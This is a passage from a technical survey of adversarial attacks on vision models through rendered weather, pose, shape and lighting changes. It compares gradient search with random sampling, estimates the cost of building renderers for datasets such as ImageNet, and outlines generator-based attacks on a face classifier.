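DINOv2's score of 14.2% under the snow attack may overstate its robustness. It scored 15.3% under the benchmark's standard pixel attack, but a stronger search with the same pixel limit reduced this to zero. The snow attack uses the same basic search as the standard pixel attack, so a stronger search might also lower the snow score.

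### Newer networks and newer fog

All six flow networks in *Distracting Downpour* date from 2022 or earlier. *On the Real-World Generalisability of Optical Flow Models* (2026) cites several successors, including SEA-RAFT, WAFT and MegaFlow, and the old figures can't be assumed to hold for them. If accuracy protects a network, as Schmalfuss and colleagues suggest, random snow should affect these successors less, but optimising the snow might still double its effect, as it did for the best of the older networks.

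Work on optimised weather continues with *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), which generates fog procedurally and uses gradients to optimise it to fool classifiers of remote-sensing images. Fog that ignores depth suits views from high above the ground better than street scenes, because everything in the image is at a similar distance from the camera.

Other recent work on driving tests detectors in fog of chosen densities rather than searching for the most harmful fog. *FogDrive* (2026) renders each scene in clear air and at visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres, using Koschmieder's law to model fog in the camera images. Training on several densities worked better than training on one, and training directly on foggy images worked better than removing the fog before detection. Two standard measures of image quality did not predict how well the detectors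 performed.

Chaar and Weidl (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling*, added fog to Waymo's driving data using generated depth images, so a dataset can still be usable if it lacks depth data. In their heaviest fog, recall was 0.076, and training a separate model for that density raised it only to 0.232. An attacker has very little to gain by optimising the fog when the detector already misses more than nine objects in ten.

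## Pose and shape attacks compared with random search

Several of the lighting, weather and foliage attacks did little damage, either because the networks were robust or because the searches were poor. Attacks on an object's pose and shape help show which, because researchers have run them in the same renderer as some of the lighting attacks and compared some of them with random sampling. Changing an object's pose usually did more damage than changing the lighting, and sampling poses at random often worked about as well as following gradients.

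### Twelve object classes in Redner

For their single-object experiments, Jain and colleagues rendered ShapeNet models from 12 classes in Redner and placed them in front of a background. The target network, VGG-16, was right on 98.6% of the 3,670 test images. The attacks could change the angle from which the camera saw the object (its pose) and move the corner points of its surface (its shape). The table gives VGG-16's accuracy after each attack, in per cent:

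| What the attacker changed | Carlini-Wagner | Iterative FGSM | Gradient descent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape | 89.2 | 86.2 | 89.7 |
| Pose | 54.3 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Pose and shape | 48.5 | 52.9 | 65.7 |

Changing the pose caused most of the drop in accuracy. In the Carlini-Wagner attack, changing the pose alone lowered accuracy by 44 points, and changing the shape as well lowered it by only 6 more. Changing the lighting in the same renderer had no effect.

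The overall figures depend heavily on cars, which make up 42% of the test images. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, accuracy on cars fell from 99.7% to 35.3%, while accuracy on aeroplanes fell only to 88.3%. VGG-16 misclassified every bus under all three attacks.

The small effect of shape in Jain and colleagues' results probably reflects their short search. Xiao and colleagues searched for much longer, keeping the camera and lights fixed and changing only the shape of objects from seven classes. They tried to make the classifier label each object as each of the other six classes. For every target class, DenseNet and Inception-v3 gave the intended label at least 98.6% of the time. So Jain and colleagues' results for shape don't show that networks tolerate dents and bumps, and their null result for lighting could have a similar cause.

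### Camera changes against lighting changes

In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) compared pose and light more directly. They also used Redner and ShapeNet, with 11 classes, and trained their networks on about 500,000 images with randomly chosen cameras and one to four lamps. Starting from images that a network classified correctly, they searched for nearby camera or lamp settings that caused an error.

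The search was an evolution strategy, which needs no gradients. It draws a batch of scenes around the current one, keeps the most harmful and draws the next batch around those. It never left the range of settings used in training, so the networks had seen similar cameras and lamps before. The table gives the success rates in per cent. It also gives the average size of the harmful change, as a percentage of the range that the parameters could take:

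| Network | Success, camera | Success, light | Size of change, camera | Size of change, light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 71 | 42 | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| Truly Shift Invariant Network | 53 | 25 | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| ViT | 85 | 65 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| DeiT | 85 | 51 | 1.3 | 4.5 |

Camera changes succeeded more often than lighting changes against every network, although they were only about a third as large. Each lamp had 11 parameters and the camera had 10 in total, so a shortage of lighting parameters can't explain the gap. The lamps could take any colour and shine from any direction, so these results provide little evidence about daylight.

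Still, the experiment shows that harmful lighting exists in Redner, so the renderer alone can't explain Jain and colleagues' null result. Their classifier, VGG-16, is a plausible cause. It was almost perfect before the attack, whereas the networks in the table were right on only 58% to 80% of ordinary test images. The less accurate networks were also easier to fool, presumably because more of the images they got right were already close to an error.

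### Five gradient steps against five samples

Jain and colleagues compared their gradient attacks with two simple sampling methods, one that draws rotations at random and one that takes them from a Halton sequence, a fixed list of points that covers a range more evenly. For each image they tried five rotations and, if any caused an error, kept the one with the most confident wrong answer. They used a wide range of ±0.75 radians (43 degrees) and a narrow range of ±0.3 radians (17 degrees).

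| Method | VGG-16 accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 98.6 | 99.7 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 48.5 | 69.7 |
| Iterative FGSM | 52.9 | 46.8 |
| Gradient descent | 65.7 | 61.2 |
| Random, wide range | 58.2 | 52.0 |
| Halton, wide range | 27.4 | 38.3 |
| Random, narrow range | 83.0 | 74.9 |
| Halton, narrow range | 75.7 | 79.3 |

On both networks, Halton sampling over the wide range did more damage than any gradient attack, even though it changed only the pose and the gradient attacks also changed the shape.

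The most evenly matched comparison is between wide-range sampling and FGSM on pose alone, against VGG-16. Both could turn the view by at most 0.75, if they used the same units. FGSM left accuracy at 61.5%, compared with 58.2% for random sampling and 27.4% for Halton sampling. The other two gradient attacks on VGG-16, and all three on ResNet-50, could move further than the samplers.

Jain and colleagues nevertheless call sampling inefficient because it takes five trials to obtain one useful image. But their gradient attacks also ran for five iterations, each of which needed a new rendering and a gradient. A sampler could render 50 to 100 poses in the time needed to compute five gradients, based on Li and colleagues' timings for Redner.

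Harmful poses weren't rare. Wide-range Halton sampling found an error for about 72% of the images, so at least one in seven of the sampled rotations must have caused an error. With so many harmful poses, an attacker has little need for a gradient. The narrow range would be a better test of gradient attacks because harmful rotations are harder to find there, but Jain and colleagues report no gradient attack with the same limit.

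The gap between Halton and random sampling is surprisingly large, since spreading five points more evenly should make only a modest difference. Cars account for more than half of the gap against VGG-16, whose accuracy on them was 43.6% with random rotations and 1.7% with Halton rotations. A Halton sequence always produces the same points, so if Jain and colleagues restarted it for every image, every car got the same five rotations. One especially bad angle would then be enough to make accuracy very low for the whole class. That would still be a weakness of the network, but a different set of five angles might give a very different result.

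### Did the gradient attacks produce better images?

A gradient attack could still be preferable if its images looked more natural or were more useful for training the network. Jain and colleagues used LPIPS, a distance based on a trained network's features, to measure how much each attacked image differed from its original. Weighting their class averages by the number of test images gives 0.43 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.42 for wide-range Halton sampling, so on average sampling changed the images no more than Carlini-Wagner did.

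Jain and colleagues also devised a measure, called information worth, of how useful a set of images should be for training. It is high when the network assigns the same label to objects of many different true classes, and it gives less weight to images that differ greatly from their originals. By their own measure, Halton sampling produced the best training images against VGG-16, scoring 1.11 compared with 0.96 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.89 for FGSM.

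In a survey, 30 people labelled 15 attacked images and compared each with its original. They chose the right class 98% of the time, which supports the assumption that the attacks had not changed the true label. But if they could see the original when they chose the label, their task was much easier than the network's. Their median ratings for the realism of the change in the Redner images averaged 6.67 out of 10, and they rated the street scenes from 3D-SDN lower. Jain and colleagues mention no survey of the sampled images, so it is unclear whether people would have found those less realistic.

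### How many poses cause errors?

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, sampled a far wider range of poses. They bought about 100 detailed 3D models and kept the 30 best, each from a different ImageNet class, such as a school bus, a park bench and a traffic light. Inception-v3 recognised the renderings 83% of the time from ordinary viewpoints. The researchers then turned each object to a random angle and moved it to a random place in front of the camera. For the median object, Inception-v3 was right in only 3.09% of these poses.

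This figure is weak evidence of how often a classifier would fail on a road, because the poses include buses that are upside down, so close that they don't fit in the picture, or so far away that they look tiny. Some of these would be hard for people to recognize too.

The tests of small changes are more informative. Alcorn and colleagues took 100 correctly classified poses of each object and changed one parameter at a time, trying 100 random values for each. The smallest rotation that caused a misclassification was typically 8 to 10 degrees, depending on the axis. Moving the object sideways by about two pixels could also cause one. However, the starting poses may already have been unusual, so an object in a common pose, such as a bus seen squarely from the front, could tolerate larger changes.

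Alcorn and colleagues repeated the random poses in bright, medium and dark light. Accuracy for a typical object varied by at most 2.29 percentage points across the three. They correctly conclude that lighting doesn't remove the problem with pose. But the experiment can't show that lighting is harmless, because accuracy was already so close to zero that it could hardly fall further. The light was also always white and came from straight above.

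### Gradients, finite differences and random search

Alcorn and colleagues also compared three ways of finding a pose that makes the classifier give a chosen wrong label. For each object, they targeted the 50 wrong labels that random sampling had produced most often. All three searches began with the best of 300 sampled poses and ran for 100 iterations. Across all pairs of object and label, the median success rate was 78% for random search, 92% for finite-difference gradients and 32% for gradients from the Neural Mesh Renderer.

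The 32% is not directly comparable with the other two figures, because the Neural Mesh Renderer produced slightly different images and needed different lighting settings. Even so, Alcorn and colleagues found its gradients surprisingly noisy, possibly because turning an object moves many edges, where this renderer uses a substitute for the true gradient. Xiao and colleagues had much more success with the same renderer, but they changed an object's shape under a fixed camera, where shading provides more of the useful information.

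Finite differences appear to beat random search, but they used far more renderings. Alcorn and colleagues described each pose with nine numbers, so every step needed 18 renderings. Including the 300 starting poses, a finite-difference run needed about 2,100 renderings and a random run about 400. An attacker could repeat the random search five times with the same number of renderings. If a single run succeeds 78% of the time, all five would fail about once in 2,000 attempts.

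The target labels also favoured random search, because it had already found all of them. Finite differences did produce more confident errors, with a typical probability of 0.41 for the chosen label against 0.29 for random search, so gradients may be more useful for strengthening an error than for finding one.

All of this applies to pose, which needs only a few parameters. Gradients are much more useful for shape, and probably for falling snow, because a random change to thousands of parameters is very unlikely to match the pattern that a gradient finds. Weather controlled by three or four numbers is more like pose, so random search should be a good first method.

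### Do harmful poses transfer?

The images that Jain and colleagues computed against VGG-16 also lowered ResNet-50's accuracy, from 99.7% to 58.8% with Carlini-Wagner, 62.1% with FGSM and 71.6% with gradient descent. FGSM images computed against ResNet-50 lowered VGG-16's accuracy to 50.9%, slightly below the 52.9% from an attack on VGG-16 itself. This is probably because the attack on ResNet-50 was allowed larger pose changes.

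The two networks did not share every weakness. ResNet-50 recognised 83% to 91% of the attacked buses, all of which VGG-16 had misclassified.

Alcorn and colleagues report even higher transfer to AlexNet, which misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence. But AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses, so selecting poses with Inception-v3 made almost no difference. The detector YOLOv3 gives better evidence of transfer. It recognised 81% of the objects in poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly and 24.5% in poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified.

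### Retraining on attacked objects

To make the classifier more robust, Jain and colleagues replaced half of its training images with attacked versions and trained it for another 20 epochs (passes through the data). They tested the result in two ways. The first reused the images that had fooled the original network. The second ran the attacks again on the retrained network, but only on 232 test images. The table gives VGG-16's accuracy in per cent when the training and the test used the same attack:

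| Attack | Old images, before | Old images, after | New attack, before | New attack, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iterative FGSM | 52.9 | 93.6 | 54.7 | 79.7 |
| Gradient descent | 65.7 | 94.6 | 68.5 | 91.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 48.5 | 95.0 | 48.3 | 87.9 |

The new attacks are the fairer test, since a real attacker would search for the retrained network's remaining errors. For FGSM, retraining recovered 89% of the lost accuracy when measured on the old images, but 56% when measured with the new attack. A score on 232 images can shift by about five points in either direction by chance, so the smaller differences between attacks could be due to chance.

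Training on Carlini-Wagner images gave the best overall protection. That network scored 88.4% against a new FGSM attack, higher than the network trained on FGSM images did. None of the retrained networks lost more than about one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary images.

The published results give no valid baseline for measuring how much retraining helped ResNet-50, because the row for the original network exactly repeats VGG-16's scores. After retraining, the scores range from 33.1% to 86.2%. The lowest is well below the 61.2% that the original ResNet-50 scored against gradient descent on the full test set, so retraining might even have made the network weaker against that attack.

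Jain and colleagues publish no scores for a network retrained on sampled poses, which would most directly test their claim that gradient attacks give better training images. Halton sampling has higher information worth, which is a reason to doubt that claim.

Alcorn and colleagues used random poses for training and found that the benefit hardly carried over to new objects. After retraining, AlexNet's error rate fell from 99.67% to 6.7% on the 30 objects used in training, but only from 99.81% to 89.2% on seven others. They had just one 3D model for most classes, so AlexNet could learn what one school bus looks like from below without learning much about buses in general. Jain and colleagues had far more variety, with 5,421 training images of cars alone. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) doubts that rendered training images offer an easy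 solution, because they would require a very large collection of high-quality 3D models, which did not exist at the time.

### Unusual views and vision-language models

Later work tests vision-language models, which take images and text as input. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka (2024) found that people were very good at this task, while Claude 3.5, GPT-4 and several modern image classifiers often failed. Gemini 1.5 also did well. When people saw the images only briefly, their performance fell to the level of the networks.

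Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, searched for adversarial poses starting from a single photograph. Their system cuts out the main object and reconstructs it in 3D. It then turns, moves or resizes the object and uses a generative model to put it back into the scene. Because it was hard to backpropagate gradients through all these stages, they used an evolution strategy over six pose parameters. A separate network scored how natural each image looked, which kept the search away from badly distorted objects.

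OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, correctly classified 98.0% of the original photographs. Its accuracy averaged 62.6% over ten random poses and fell to 18.0% on the pose at the centre of the region the search had found. This comparison overstates the search's advantage, because it sets one selected pose against the average of random ones. Accuracy averaged 54.0% over ten poses drawn from around that centre, only about nine points below the random average. The most damaging of ten random poses would have been a fairer comparison for the selected pose, but Ruan and colleagues don't report it.

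Random poses also caused most of GPT-4o's drop in accuracy when answering questions about images. Its accuracy fell from 75.4% to 56.3% with random poses and to 50.3% with the pose that Ruan and colleagues had optimised on another model.

Some of these errors may come from the reconstruction rather than the pose. Ruan and colleagues compare the new images with untouched photographs, not with reconstructions of the objects in their original pose. They also reproduced harmful poses of 12 real objects on video. OpenCLIP correctly classified all the normal photographs, none of the generated images and 51.3% of the video frames. The real poses therefore caused about half as many errors as the generated images. Small differences in the pose or the camera may explain part of the gap.

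These models are now several generations old. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tests newer models such as GPT-5, although it doesn't search for the worst view. The models had to judge how far a task had progressed by comparing an image with a demonstration. Most did worse when the two had different viewpoints, and the drop was especially large for small and medium-sized models. Step-by-step reasoning helped strong models such as GPT-5 only modestly when the viewpoints differed, and often made them less accurate when the viewpoint stayed the same.

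## What it costs to build a renderer for a dataset

Each attack so far used a renderer and 3D models that somebody had already made. Anyone who wants to attack a classifier on a different dataset may have to make their own first. Free programs such as Blender, PyTorch3D and Mitsuba can compute an image of any scene, so most of the work is building the scenes. A hand-built renderer has models, materials, lights and controls that people made for one domain, such as streets.

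### The parts of a hand-built renderer

An asset is a 3D model with its surface materials, ready to place in a scene. A renderer for a dataset needs assets for every class, and several other things besides:

| What it needs | Purpose | What adds to the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assets | Give every class something to render | More classes, and more variety within each |
| Materials | Make paint, fur, glass and leaves reflect light correctly | More kinds of surface |
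| Backgrounds | Put objects in plausible surroundings | More kinds of place |
| Lights | Make objects, surroundings and shadows match | More times of day and kinds of weather |
| Controls | Provide a parameter for each change of interest | More changes, especially those that suit only one class |
| Gradients | Guide the search | More operations and more moving edges |
| Labels | Keep the right answer known after a change | More classes that resemble one another |
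| Realism | Make errors carry over to camera images | More of everything above |

Some controls need to be built only once. A parameter for the sun's height changes the light, so it works for a bus, a dog or a teapot. A parameter that opens a car door or bends a dog's leg works for only one kind of object, so the next kind needs a new one. For rain, one program can draw the drops in every scene, but each material needs its own wet version. Controls for shape can also make surfaces pass through themselves. Hull and colleagues note that attacks on 3D models often need extra smoothing or penalties to prevent this.

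A renderer makes some labels easier to obtain. The scene description contains each object's position, so the renderer can calculate a new bounding box after a car moves. *3DB*, a testing framework built on photorealistic simulation, also outputs each pixel's depth and the object it belongs to. But no renderer can calculate when a deformed mug has become a cup. As a dataset gains classes, more of them closely resemble each other, so an object can change less before its label becomes doubtful.

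### Why streets are easier than ImageNet

Driving scenes need relatively little variety because the camera stays at about the same height, most roads look alike, and a few kinds of object matter most. 3D-SDN, the system behind the weather and foliage attacks, used only eight vehicle models. The test images of Jain and colleagues contained cars and buses but no pedestrians, whose models would have needed moving joints.

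Attacks that repaint a vehicle need even fewer assets. Hull and colleagues describe one that used an Audi e-Tron in the driving simulator CARLA and another that used a Tesla Model 3. CARLA already had the roads, buildings and weather. According to the survey, many attacks through renderers target self-driving cars, while robots and drones receive little attention.

ImageNet's 1,000 classes include dozens of dog breeds as well as food, tools, buildings and sea creatures. Many of these have surfaces that a simple renderer can't reproduce. Liu and colleagues use a renderer that treats every surface as matt. They explain that milk and skin tend to look like plastic because renderers commonly ignore light that enters a surface and comes out elsewhere. Ignoring this light matters much more for a jellyfish than for a T-shirt.

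One 3D model per class isn't enough, at least for training. When Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet on 30 objects, mostly with one 3D model per class, the benefit hardly carried over to new objects. An ImageNet classifier needs several 3D models for every class, while a car detector needs them only for cars.

### Fifteen mailboxes

Jain and colleagues used only 12 classes in their ShapeNet experiment, and some of them had few 3D models. Cars had 5,421 training images and 1,549 test images, but towers had only 87 and 25, and mailboxes had 53 and 15. The researchers attribute the imbalance to a lack of samples in ShapeNet.

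After the Carlini-Wagner attack, VGG-16 recognised two of the 15 mailboxes, or 13%. With so few test images, each one changes the accuracy by almost seven percentage points, and the result is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 2% and 40%. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about mailboxes, though it provides a lot about cars.

The researchers also avoided building 3D surroundings. They used Redner to render only the object, then blended it with a background picture. This makes it easy to use many backgrounds, but the background doesn't light the object, and the object casts no shadow on the background. Changes in lighting also affected only the object. Lighting that changed the whole scene might have affected the classifier more than the object lighting, which had no effect in their tests.

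### Adapting a renderer that already exists

Jain and colleagues used the existing 3D-SDN and Virtual KITTI for their street experiment, but still had to write about 1,000 lines of code, partly to make the whole chain differentiable. Their experiment in Redner, which already provided gradients, took 618 lines. Line counts are a crude measure of labour, and these exclude the work of building the renderers and datasets.

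The licence for 3D-SDN also prevented the researchers from publishing their street code, though they did publish the Redner code. Anyone who wants to repeat the street attack has to make the changes again.

Generated images also made 3D-SDN easier to train. Virtual KITTI's renderer also produced exact positions and a class for every pixel, and photographs seldom come with such complete labels. Yao and colleagues also applied 3D-SDN to Cityscapes, a set of real street photographs, but moving it to a new set of photographs would probably still require retraining at least part of it.

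Even on Virtual KITTI, 3D-SDN produced artefacts, so the researchers retrained SqueezeDet for 24,000 steps on 6,339 re-rendered images to get it used to them. They published scores only for the retrained detector, so it is unknown how much re-rendering alone reduced the original detector's performance.

On a scale of 1 to 10, viewers rated the realism of the changes at an average median of 4.26 for the street images and 6.67 for the Redner images. Jain and colleagues attribute the lower score to the poor rendering quality of 3D-SDN. But the street images did better on an automatic measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when two sets of images have more similar features. The distance was 0.10 for the street scenes, while the averages for each class in Redner ranged from 4.3 to 32.0 for the gradient attacks on VGG-16.

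The measure compares attacked images with their source images. If the source images had already been through 3D-SDN, both sets contained the same artefacts, which would explain why the measure did not detect a fault that people could see. The two experiments also differed in the number and type of images, so their scores may not be comparable. Either way, a low distance is poor evidence that a renderer is realistic.

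### When the renderer causes the error

Suppose a classifier recognises a rendered bus at noon but not at dusk. Real buses may be harder to recognise at dusk, or the renderer may handle dusk badly, for example by turning the reflections in the windows into flat grey patches. The rendered bus may also have looked slightly wrong from the start, so the classifier barely recognised it at noon and almost any change would have caused an error.

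Most experiments begin with a rendering that the network gets right. This excludes renderer flaws that cause an error before the scene changes, but not flaws that appear only at dusk or only lower the network's confidence. Liu and colleagues went further by choosing cameras and backgrounds that gave correct initial answers. This was necessary to measure an attack, but it also removed the cases where the renderer's flaws were most obvious.

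A search for the worst case makes the problem bigger because it exploits anything that raises the loss, including the renderer's mistakes. A network might handle every real scene within the attacker's limits but be fooled by an artefact that the renderer produces in one scene out of a hundred. Random tests would then show an error rate of 1%, close to the true rate of zero. A perfect search would find the artefact every time, giving the attack a success rate of 100%.

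Neither of the two common choices of target network solves the problem. Jain and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues, and Madan and colleagues trained or retrained their networks on renderings. A network trained this way can adapt to the renderer's usual flaws, so its errors are more likely to come from the scene change. But it is no longer the network that anyone would use on photographs, and it may have different weaknesses. Liu and colleagues attacked a network trained on photographs, which is a more realistic target, but the renderer's flaws could have caused any of its errors.

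The best way to check whether an attack depends on flaws in the renderer is to recreate the scene outside it. Xiao and colleagues moved their deformed objects from one renderer to another, and only about 60% still caused an error. Some of the other 40% may have depended on flaws in the first renderer, though small differences in shading could also undo a carefully optimised attack. Photographing a real object is a stronger test, but it takes far more work.

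### Sixteen classes in Blender

*3DB* shows how much of ImageNet a research team could cover by hand. Its experiments use 3D models from 16 of the 1,000 classes, mostly small household objects, tools, fruit and sports balls. It renders the models in Blender and provides more than ten types of ready-made control.

Backgrounds were much easier to obtain than objects. The team downloaded 408 panoramic images that record how much light arrives from each direction. Each panorama provides both the background and the lighting for the object, so the two match. To save computing time, the researchers used only 20 panoramas in the tests with all the objects.

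They first placed each object in an easy pose on a white background and tested a ResNet-18 classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. The table compares its accuracy on the renderings with its accuracy on ImageNet photographs of the same class, in per cent, for eight of the 16 classes:

| Class | Rendered object | ImageNet photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banana | 96.8 | 82 |
| Baseball | 100 | 66 |
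| Bowl | 17.5 | 84 |
| Drill | 63.3 | 40 |
| Golf ball | 95.0 | 82 |
| Hammer | 65.6 | 54 |
| Lemon | 100 | 76 |
| Mug | 13.4 | 42 |

Average accuracy makes the renderer seem to match photographs better than it does. The average was 69% for the renderings and 66% for the photographs, but individual objects differed widely in both directions. Most objects were easier to recognise when rendered, probably because they had no clutter behind them, while accuracy on the bowl fell by more than 66 points.

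The poor results for the bowl and the mug may have causes other than bad rendering. An ImageNet class contains many different bowls, while the renderings show only one, which may be unusual or, with no food in it, may look unlike the bowls in photographs. For the mug, the classifier's prediction depended on what was inside. The researchers built a control that filled the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee, and the predicted class stayed the same for all the liquids in only 20.7% of the views.

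The background also affected accuracy. Average accuracy across the objects was five times as high in a factory yard as in front of a grey pier. The mug was easiest to recognise against skies, fields and mountains and hardest indoors or in a city, where most mugs are found. The researchers link this to clutter, since accuracy fell as the number of edges in the background rose. A network tested with a renderer that has 20 backgrounds could therefore look strong or weak depending on which 20 were chosen.

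Materials had an even larger effect. When the researchers covered objects with the skins of animals such as cows, crocodiles and zebras, accuracy fell by 90 to 95% on images the network had previously classified correctly. Making a hammer's metal slightly too dull is a much smaller mistake than giving the hammer zebra stripes, but a network that relies this much on surfaces could easily be sensitive to small mistakes in a material too.

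### Checking the renderings against a real room

To check whether the errors they found were real, the *3DB* team used a studio room for which they had a fairly accurate 3D model. They took some objects from a collection that came with 3D models, and bought and scanned others. Scanning records reflections as part of an object's colour and doesn't capture how metallic or shiny its surface is, so they had to adjust the materials by hand.

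For each object, they chose five rendered scenes that ResNet-18 classified correctly and five that it misclassified. They then placed the object in the real room, using a phone app they had written to match its position to the rendering, and photographed it. In 85% of cases, the classifier was either right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both.

Because half the selected renderings were right and half wrong, an uninformative renderer would have produced 50% agreement. The observed 85% is good evidence that most of the errors were real, although the results disagreed in about one case in seven. The researchers had also modelled the objects and room with unusual care, so models from an online shop in front of a downloaded panorama might produce lower agreement.

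Agreement was better for simple, non-metallic objects such as the bowl, mug and sandal than for metal ones such as the hammer and drill. If these were the same bowl and mug as in the accuracy test, their low scores there probably came more from the objects and the classifier than from flaws in the rendering. The results for metal are more worrying for lighting attacks on cars, because car paint and glass are also shiny.

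### Seventy animals in Unreal Engine

*PUG* (2023), from Meta and its academic partners, tries to make photorealistic test images easier to produce. It uses Unreal Engine, a game engine, and assets that the researchers bought from the engine's store or took from Sketchfab, a website for sharing 3D models. They import the assets, build a general scene with adjustable settings and compile it into a program. Other researchers can then request images with a few lines of Python, without learning the game engine.

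One of its datasets, PUG: Animals, contains 215,040 images, one for every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four surface textures and four camera angles. Each image took about one second to render on a single graphics processor, so the whole set took around an hour on 64 of them.

Because the same elephant appears on a road and in a museum, a tester can attribute a difference in accuracy to the background. This control is hard to get with photographs, where the animal changes along with the place. But the renderer could also cause the difference. If the lighting in the rendered museum makes the elephant look artificial, a classifier may fail there even though it would recognise an elephant in a real museum.

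The dataset also gives an idea of how many backgrounds a renderer needs. The researchers trained ResNet-50 on all the animals in front of 50 backgrounds, and it was right more than 99% of the time on those images. Its accuracy was about 80% in front of the other 14 backgrounds, and much lower when it was trained with only 30. The animals were the same in both sets, so even 50 backgrounds did not teach the network to ignore the surroundings. A network trained mostly on photographs would have seen far more places, so having few backgrounds is more of a problem for training on renderings than for testing with them.

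Neither Unreal Engine nor Blender provides gradients, so both suit random tests and other searches that need only images. At one second per image and two images per coefficient, a finite-difference gradient for the 147 lighting coefficients of Liu and colleagues would take almost five minutes per step. *3DB* suggests replacing Blender with a differentiable renderer, but users would also have to write new controls for it.

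### An estimate for all 1,000 classes

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how long it would take to render images for every ImageNet class. PUG: Animals contains 3,072 images per animal. Applying the same variations to 1,000 classes, with one asset each, would produce about 3.1 million images. At *PUG*'s speed, 64 graphics processors could render them in about 13 hours. With ten assets per class, rendering would take less than six days.

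Labour would take much longer. Ten assets for each of 1,000 classes is 10,000 assets, and at an hour each to find, check and adjust, the work would take one person about six years. The hour is a guess and may be too low. Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 models and kept only the best 30. At that rate, 10,000 good assets would require more than 33,000 candidates.

Controls for particular classes would add to this. One *3DB* researcher went from the idea of filling the mug to finished results in less than a day. At a day each, one such experiment for each of 1,000 classes would take around four years of work. General controls for the camera, sun and fog would add much less, because they work for every class.

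Testing ten levels each of cloud, fog and sun height would multiply the 3.1 million images by 1,000. Rendering that many images would also take a lot of computation, so a search or a random sample makes more sense than trying every combination.

A tester doesn't have to cover the whole dataset. Sixteen classes are enough to show that a classifier depends too much on backgrounds, and a random sample of 50 could give a fair estimate for all 1,000. But researchers usually choose classes for which they can find good 3D models rather than sampling at random, which favours rigid, manufactured objects over jellyfish and plates of food.

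Training is more demanding, because if only some classes have renderings, a network may learn to associate the look of a rendering with those classes. Similarly, the network of Liu and colleagues could have learned to call any strangely lit round object an orange. But training images don't have to be perfect. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a mixture of 10% real and 90% simulated data did as well as real data alone. A renderer may therefore help improve a network even if it isn't yet good enough to show why the network fails.

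### Why few attacks change the light

Only two of the works surveyed by Hull and colleagues attack illumination, compared with 15 that attack texture. These numbers slightly understate the interest in light and weather, because the survey leaves out the lighting tests of Jain and colleagues and counts the snow in *Distracting Downpour* as geometry.

The survey's explanation is a lack of suitable tools. PyTorch3D and Mitsuba 3 both provide the gradient for light, which is among the easiest to compute, but a realistic change of light also requires correct materials, shadows, and surroundings that respond to the same light. An attacker who wants to repaint a car, by contrast, needs only the car's surface to be adjustable.

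According to the survey, differentiable renderers often lack the varied scenes, weather and driving functions of a simulator. Many researchers therefore use two renderers. Some compute a texture or shape in a differentiable renderer, which supplies the gradients, and then test it under realistic conditions in Blender or the Unity game engine. This works less well for attacks on the light or weather, because the attacker wants to optimise the conditions themselves.

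The lack of tools is probably only one reason texture attacks are popular. Hull and colleagues also point to history: the first adversarial attacks were on flat images, and a texture is a flat image wrapped around an object. Texture also suits an attacker in the physical world, who can print a pattern but can't control sunlight. Better lighting tools would therefore help testers more than attackers.

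### Larger libraries and generated models

Public libraries such as Objaverse, which draws on models from Sketchfab, make it faster to find an asset. They are most useful for classes that 3D artists like to model. A library may have hundreds of cars but few good mailboxes, as ShapeNet did. A model made for a game may also have the right shape but materials that look correct only under the game's lighting.

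Infinigen generates natural scenes from rules, so nobody has to model each plant or rock separately. The rules have settings, so a user can change a plant's growth or the weather and generate the scene again. An attacker could use them to grow a branch in front of an object, which was not possible with the foliage parameter of Jain and colleagues. But someone still has to write separate rules for each kind of object. Infinigen also relies on Blender, so an attacker would have to search without gradients.

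Generators that turn a sentence or a photograph into a 3D model could in principle supply assets for every class. Much of the work would then shift from modelling to checking. A person would have to confirm that a generated dog is the intended breed, has a plausible back and is the right size. A classifier could check the models faster, but it would discard the objects it misclassifies, the ones a tester most wants to keep.

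Materials are likely to remain a problem for 3D models made from photographs, because a photograph records an object's colour and the light on it together. *3DB* reports that even careful scanning left reflections in the colour. If a generated car's colour includes a highlight from the noon sun, the highlight will stay on the bonnet when an attacker moves the sun to the horizon. The lighting in the image would then be inconsistent, so a classifier's error would be weak evidence of how it handles dusk.

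## Learned image generators used instead of renderers

An attacker can avoid most of the work of building a renderer by training a network on photographs to generate the images. The generator then replaces the renderer R in the formula F(R(θ)), and θ becomes the generator's inputs. Some inputs are named attributes, such as "eyeglasses" or "night". Others are latent codes, which are lists of numbers that acquired their meaning during training, like the weather and foliage parameters of Jain and colleagues.

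In principle, this works for any dataset with enough images, including jellyfish and plates of food. But nobody designed the generator's controls individually, so an attacker who changes one can't be sure what else in the picture will change.

### From a photograph to a wrong answer

Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, attacked a classifier that labels faces as male or female. One of their generators was a Fader Network, which edits a photograph by strengthening or weakening a chosen attribute. To fool the classifier by adding glasses to a woman's face, the attack would go through these steps:

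1. An encoder turns the photograph x into a code z, which should describe everything about the face except whether it has glasses.
2. A decoder combines z with a number a, the strength of the glasses, and generates a new image G(x, a).
3. The classifier scores the new image. The loss is the Carlini-Wagner term, here max(0, Φ_female − Φ_male).
4. Backpropagation through the classifier and the decoder gives the derivative of the loss with respect to a. The attacker changes a to lower the loss and leaves z alone.
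5. The decoder generates another image, and the search continues until the classifier changes its answer or the steps run out.
6. Somebody checks that the final image still shows a woman.

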